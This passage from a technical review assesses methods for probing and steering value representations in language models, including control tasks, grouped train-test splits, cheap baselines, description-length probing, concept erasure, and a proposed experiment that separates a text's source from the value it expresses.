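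This is good evidence that the vectors affect which value an answer favours, but not that they affect only that. On four subjects unrelated to values from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, steering reduced average accuracy from 47.6% to 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The full method adds a separate detector that switches steering off when a prompt does not involve the value, and accuracy is then 45.5%. The detector makes the method more practical but does not make the vectors more specific.

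The comparison methods were other ways of changing a model's values. They did not include a random vector of the same length or the vector for a different value, either of which would be a useful control. If the benevolence vector also made answers favour tradition, for example by making them less balanced in general, the tradition vector's success rate would be weaker evidence that its effect is specific to tradition.

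Didenko and colleagues also intervened in their four models by inserting the difference between the average hidden states for the two choices, then counted how often the model's answer changed. At the most effective layer, the rate ranged from 50% for Gemma to 100% for Qwen3, both on the sacred–secular axis. These percentages are consistent with a test that used only scenarios in which the model had given its less common answer, with at most 25 scenarios per axis. Gemma's 66.7% on the other axis would then be four scenarios out of six. If so, the intervention pushed each model back to its usual answer, and anything that disrupted its processing of the scenario might have done the same.

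Two further results make this worry more serious. In three of the models, the intervention worked about as well at the first layer, before the model had processed the scenario, as at any other layer. T-lite's sacred–secular vector also reversed all nine of the choices tested when it was transferred to Qwen3, although the two models' own directions were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.006). A vector can evidently reverse Qwen3's choices without lying along Qwen3's own value direction, unless the two models' directions are better aligned at the layer used for the transfer.

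Steering shows what a direction can do when a researcher amplifies it, which may differ from what it does in normal use, as Didenko and colleagues note about their own results. A complementary test is to erase the information and observe what changes.

### From abstract statements to concrete events

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on abstract statements about a value also works on concrete cases. They used six open models and ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity, courage and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 on unrelated subjects. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o rated every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how closely it related to the value. The probes learned to predict these ratings, which measure relevance to the value and do not distinguish, for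 example, praise of patriotism from criticism of it.

The researchers chose the layer that scored best on a held-out tenth of the explanations, usually a middle layer. They also used this tenth as the abstract test, so those scores have the selection bias described above. They did not use the concrete texts to choose the layer. These texts were stories by GPT-4o and passages from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. In one example, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, which implies curiosity without using the word.

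The probes transferred to the event texts. In Qwen3-8B, the matching probe had the highest average score of the ten for every set of event texts. On texts about patriotism, the patriotism probe scored 0.25 and the next highest scored 0.16. On texts about curiosity, the scores were 0.12 and 0.08. Across the ten values, the best non-matching probe scored on average 32% lower than the matching one, compared with 23% lower on the abstract texts. Across the six models, this average gap on event texts ranged from 20% to 32%.

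A probe did not always score highest on texts about its own value. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the equality probe scored higher on texts about integrity (0.23) than on texts about equality (0.21). All these figures are averages over large sets of texts, so they do not show how often a probe would identify the right value in a single story.

The transfer to concrete decisions is weaker evidence than the transfer to events. For decisions, the researchers asked the model to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value" and applied the probes to the hidden states of its analysis. The analysis may well name the value, which would make the text abstract again.

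Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering Qwen3-8B positively along the equality vector made it more likely to judge an event relevant to equality and to choose the option associated with equality, while negative steering had the opposite effect. The model's judgements of abstract statements hardly changed. They report the same pattern for the other models and suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" in a model.

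A simpler explanation is the choice of test texts. The abstract statements were either clearly about the value or clearly not, so the model was almost certain about each one. For the concrete cases, the researchers removed the texts on which it was nearly certain. Adding 1 to the log-odds of "relevant" raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 99% only to 99.6%. The same effect inside the model would therefore look large for the concrete cases and negligible for the abstract statements. Zhang and colleagues mention that the judgements were polarised. A fair comparison would need abstract statements about which the model is as unsure as it is about the concrete cases.

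### Rewording the question and predicting behaviour

A probe trained on a model's choices, as in GYROval, can be no more meaningful than those choices. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) used 206 questions from the World Values Survey to test how stable such choices are. They use "probing" to mean reading a model's values from its answers rather than from its hidden states. They compared three methods: the probability of each option's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and the answers in ten generated samples.

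The researchers varied the style of the prompt, reversed the order of the option labels, and replaced letters with numbers. These changes often altered the preferred answer, whichever method they used, even though the meaning of the question stayed the same. Larger models were more stable, and the probability of the whole answer was the most stable measure overall. For some models, more than half the answers changed depending on whether the researchers measured the probability of the letter "A" with or without a space in front of it.

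Didenko and colleagues' results with 20 models are more reassuring in some respects. Translating the scenarios into Russian, which they tried with eleven of the models, shifted scores by only about three percentage points on average, and changing the randomness of sampling made almost no difference. But the model's role had a large effect. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular side 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% when acting on a user's behalf. The researchers used a single prompt template, so they did not test the changes of wording that caused problems for Shen and colleagues.

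Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model's measured values predict what it favours in practice. For each survey question, GPT-4-turbo wrote ten everyday scenarios, each with two actions that reflect opposite answers. In one scenario about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in. One action is to prepare a room, and the other is to look for assisted living nearby. The models rated each action separately, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' answers to the survey question.

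Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, the survey answers account for only 9% of the variance in the ratings. Two Qwen models reached about 0.4 with generated answers, while some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from *STONIC*, another study by Chetvergov and colleagues. In that study, the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

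Measurement noise could account for part of this. If the survey answers and the action ratings each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Shen and colleagues averaged over prompt variants to reduce the noise, but GPT-4-turbo both wrote and checked the scenarios, and some may be poor tests of the value in question. Rating an action also differs from taking it, so the correlation with real behaviour could be higher or lower.

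Hidden-state probes might do better because they do not depend on the model's choice of an option letter, but the GYROval probes have not been tested this way. The benchmark's existing scenarios would be enough for such a test. Researchers could train a probe on the scenarios in which a model judges other people, then check whether it predicts the model's choices in the scenarios where the model acts for a user, with the order of the options reversed.

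## Controls that separate value content from other signals

A probe can get a value label right by recognising the question, the author's style or a single word. Researchers who probe for grammar have developed controls for the same problem. Most of these also work on value data, but some need changes because they were designed for single words, not whole texts.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe succeeds because the embedding encodes grammar or because the probe memorises each word's label. Their probes predicted the part of speech of words from ELMo's vectors. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them for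 each word during training. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising the control labels.

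Hewitt and Liang's control task works because words recur. They note that a probe's best possible score on it is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. The simplest version for whole texts would give each text a random label, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks in roughly these terms. But whole texts hardly ever recur. If every test text is new, memorising doesn't help, the control score stays at chance, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not apply when all the test words are new.

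A control for whole texts can detect memorisation only if it assigns random labels to something that appears in both training and test data, such as a question or a source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether an intervention with a hidden state will succeed. Success is more likely with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the second control.

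Both controls are easy to adapt. The first would give each question a random value category, shared by all its paraphrases and answers. A high score would mean that the probe recognises questions and that texts from the same question appear in both the training and test sets. The second would shuffle the real categories among texts with the same question. If researchers give every answer its question's category, this shuffle changes nothing, so selectivity is zero and no probe could separate the value from the question on that data.

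Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a high control score must come from the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. Embeddings encode word identity, so a control label can be easy to read from them. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two grammatical properties because word identity was easier to read than the property.

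These objections are fair, but they matter less if the control is used to check the data. A high score on random question labels is a reason to change the split, whatever it implies about the probe.

### Grouped splits

Suppose two models, X and Y, each answer four questions. Questions 1 and 2 are about security, and questions 3 and 4 are about tradition. Each answer's embedding has five coordinates. The first four identify the question, with 10 for the question answered and 0 for the others. The fifth is 0 for X and 1 for Y. Nothing in the embedding represents what the two security questions have in common.

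The first split holds out one answer at a time, which is an extreme form of random split. When X's answer to question 1 is the test text, Y's answer to the same question is still in the training data. A linear probe for value categories learns that a high first coordinate indicates security, and it classifies the test answer correctly. A 1-NN probe for source labels copies the label of Y's answer and is wrong, as in the earlier four-point example.

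Under a grouped split, the probes are trained on questions 1 and 3 and tested on questions 2 and 4. The linear probe learns nothing about the second and fourth coordinates, so its predictions are no better than chance. The training answers nearest to X's answer to question 2 are now X's own, by a small margin, so the 1-NN probe classifies it correctly.

| Split | Linear probe, value categories | 1-NN probe, source labels |
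|---|---|---|
| One answer held out at a time | 100% | 0% |
| Grouped by question | 50% | 100% |

The same overlap raises the value-category score and lowers the source-label score, because answers to the same question share a value category but not a source label. Paraphrases also raise the value-category score. For example, each of UniVaR's training questions comes in five versions. Suppose someone trained a probe on a random 80% of all the versions to predict which of the 87 values each came from. The chance that none of a test question's other four versions would be in the training data is about $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, so nearly every test question would have a close copy there with the same label.

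ValuePrism has the opposite problem, because it pairs one situation with several values. The unfunny joke could appear with kindness in the training data and with honesty in the test data. A probe that mainly recognises the situation would then wrongly predict kindness. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this effect in data made up of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. At one layer, a probe's accuracy was 24.4%, well below chance, with a random split, and 56% when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split.

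The amount by which random splits inflate scores varies widely. In *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026), grouping by document lowered logistic regression's score by 15 percentage points and a tree-based classifier's by 37. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), random splits inflated the accuracy of word-based classifiers by 0.8 to 8.6 points. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in models' reasoning, found almost no difference between random and grouped splits. It is safest to report results from both kinds of split.

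Grouping also affects the margin of error. Answers to the same question are not independent, so 40 answers to each of 50 questions provide much less evidence than 2,000 unrelated texts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of answers.

Related texts can also share an author. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a study of time-series benchmarks, treats a train-test split as leaking if the same subject or device appears in both sets, since a classifier may then recognise the source instead of the class. A value probe may likewise recognise which chatbot wrote an answer, so a claim that it works on any chatbot needs to be tested on chatbots whose answers were not in the training data.

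### Cheap baselines

Four simple comparisons can rule out some of the less interesting explanations for a probe's score.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Classifier on word counts | Vocabulary alone gives the label away |
| Classifier on text length | Some sources or categories have longer texts |
| Probe on an untrained encoder | Word identity and network architecture are enough |
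| Probe trained on shuffled labels | The procedure produces good scores from nothing |

Word counts can be a strong baseline for embedding probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a user's query requires, a taxonomy unrelated to values. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes classified 94.0% of ordinary queries correctly, compared with 83.3% for word counts. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the scores fell to 60.5% and 38.6%. The gap grew from 10.7 to 21.9 percentage points, so the harder queries give better evidence that the probes use more than vocabulary. Value data could include similar cases, such as ValuePrism's example of stealing bread for a starving child.

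Even carefully matched texts can contain verbal cues. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, wrote 200 pairs of sentences whose moral difference comes from only one or two mild words, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A word-based classifier still reached 63% accuracy when both sentences in each pair were kept together in either the training set or the test set. In a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of pair and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost no distinguishing words with the others. The probes still detected the moral distinction in the fourth type.

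*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined internal features that seemed to respond to moral content in 14 models. These features responded mostly to the last word of the prompt, especially if it was a moral word such as "morally". A value probe should therefore also work on prompts that do not mention values or morality.

An untrained encoder is a strong baseline because even random layers pass on information about which words a text contains. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo's trained word vectors but gave the layers above them random weights. Accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, and accuracy on a harder task, classifying the relation between two nouns, fell from 75.2% to 69.1%. If an untrained BERT scored close to the trained model's 10.57% on source labels,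 pre-training would have contributed little to that result.

Shuffled labels mainly detect mistakes in the procedure. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists above-chance accuracy on random labels as a sign that the choice of features used information from the test data. The GYROval researchers reported the best of up to 42 layers for each model. Repeating that whole procedure many times with shuffled labels would show how high the best layer scores by luck.

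Shuffling labels can reveal leakage through paraphrases only if all paraphrases of a question get the same shuffled label. An ordinary shuffle gives them different labels, which destroys the pattern that the probe could exploit.

### Description length

Probes on two embeddings can reach the same accuracy even if the label is much easier to learn from one of them. Voita and Titov measure this difference by treating the probe as a compression tool. Suppose Alice has the embeddings and labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident error.

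Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so the cost of learning one has to count as well. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ categories. Both then train the same probe on this block and use it for the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end. If $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ texts and $S$ is the number of blocks, the total is

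$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

For example, 1,000 texts in ten value categories could be split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The labels in the first block take 332 bits to encode with any embedding. With embedding A, the probe learns quickly, and each label in the later blocks takes 1.5 bits, for a total of 1,682. With embedding B, each label takes 3 bits in the second block and 1.5 in the third, for a total of 2,282. The two probes do equally well by the last block, but the code for B is longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that level.

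Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random control labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). Description length gave the more sensible result, with 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones, using a version of the method that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

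Description length would be useful for data like ValueEval's, where each value is rare and macro F1 depends heavily on the threshold, because it uses the predicted probabilities directly and needs no threshold. The baseline should be a code based on how common each value is, not one that treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely.

A label with a short description length is easy to learn, but the probe may have learned it from signals unrelated to values. For example, if one model begins most answers with the same disclaimer, the label identifying that model as the source will take few bits to encode. Paraphrases can also shorten the code if one version falls in an early block and another in a later one, so related texts should stay in the same block.

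Pimentel and colleagues point out that an embedding cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, because the encoder computes it from the text alone. They conclude that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract the information rather than on how much there is. They also recommend comparing a probe on the full embedding with one given only the word. In this comparison, BERT added at most 12% more information about grammatical relations. For values, the equivalent would be the number of bits an embedding saves beyond word counts.

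### Erasure

A researcher can also remove a property from the embedding and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat the majority baseline. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with its performance after removing the same number of random directions.

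Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT evidently uses this information. A probe could also detect whether a word begins a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy against a majority baseline of 59.3%, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property lowered word-prediction accuracy.

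In a generative model, a researcher could erase the direction for a value such as security and count how many of the model's choices change. A finished embedding has no choices to count, so the researcher can instead erase source information from it and test whether a probe still predicts value categories. The UniVaR data do not allow this test because they are labelled only by source.

Elazar and colleagues' procedure can do a lot of damage. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random ones was nearly as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends more precise methods. The simpler one, for a property with two values, removes only the direction $v$ that connects the average embeddings of the two groups:

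$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

Both methods remove only what a linear probe can use. If each of two labels occupies a pair of opposite corners of a square, as in the example used to introduce the probes, their averages coincide and the methods remove nothing. A k-NN probe would still classify the texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased embeddings with non-linear classifiers. Newer methods also target non-linear information, and the one in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) lowered probe accuracy to near chance in some settings. *MANCE* (2026) adds a step that keeps the edited vectors close to those a model would naturally produce.

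A harder problem arises when source and value share directions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that removing one of two directions with cosine similarity $\rho$ leaves only $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length. If the source and value directions have a similarity of 0.8, erasing the source also removes 64% of the value direction's squared length. A drop in the value probe's accuracy would then not show that the probe had relied on style. Directions found from value labels may also capture more than values. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), changing a model along an axis derived from its value judgements also changed its answers in sentiment analysis. Erasing such an axis could remove information about approval and disapproval in general.

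### Crossing source with value

The controls above can reduce the influence of source on a value probe, but they work best when source and value vary independently in the data. A researcher can arrange this by having each model write answers for both sides of each question.

For example, eight models could answer 40 questions that set security against personal freedom, such as whether a city should install street cameras. Each model writes two answers per question, one arguing from security and one from freedom, within the same length limit, which gives 640 texts. For half of the questions, the answer arguing from security should be "no" (for instance, whether to leave a steady job to start a business), so that the probe cannot succeed by separating "yes" from "no".

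Four combinations of training and test data distinguish the main hypotheses, and all four use new questions for testing. Chance accuracy is 50% for predicting the value and 12.5% for predicting which of the eight models is the source.

| Label | Training texts | Test texts | Value only | Source only | Both, independent | Both, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Models A–D | Models A–D | High | Chance | High | High |
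| Value | Models A–D | Models E–H | High | Chance | High | Near chance |
| Source | Security answers | Security answers | Chance | High | High | High |
| Source | Security answers | Freedom answers | Chance | High | High | Near chance |

The "entangled" column covers the case where each model argues for each side in its own way. One model might defend security with statistics and freedom with anecdotes, while another does the reverse. A probe could then learn both labels without learning anything that carries over to a new model or to the other side. Real results would probably fall between the columns. The drop from the first row to the second would indicate how much a value probe depends on having seen the same models in training. The drop from the third row to the fourth would indicate how much a source probe depends on which side the models are arguing for.

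Even if a probe scored well at classifying values, its scores would still need to be compared with those from word counts, since arguments for security tend to mention danger and protection. A better test would use new questions on which arguments for security use few such words. Testing on a different pair of opposed values would not solve the problem, because the labels would change too.

The same texts would allow a direct test of UniVaR's distances. The test would compare pairs of texts in which two different models argue for security with pairs in which the same model argues once for security and once for freedom. The texts in each pair would address different questions. The first kind of pair should be closer on average if the embedding mainly represents expressed values, and the second if it mainly represents the source. One version of UniVaR is public, so the experiment would be fairly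 easy to run.

None of the value-probing experiments described so far used this design, though some had parts of it. Cahyawijaya and colleagues collected answers from 15 models, but each model gave only its own answer. Jin and colleagues' texts for ConVA argue for both sides, but GPT-4o wrote them all.

The design's main weakness is that it tests only the values a text expresses on request. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values models express unasked with those they express when prompted, and finds some neurons shared by both and others specific to each. A probe trained on requested arguments might therefore do worse on a model's ordinary answers. To test this, a researcher could ask the same models the same kind of questions without assigning a side, have people judge which value each answer favours, and compare the probe's predictions with their judgements.
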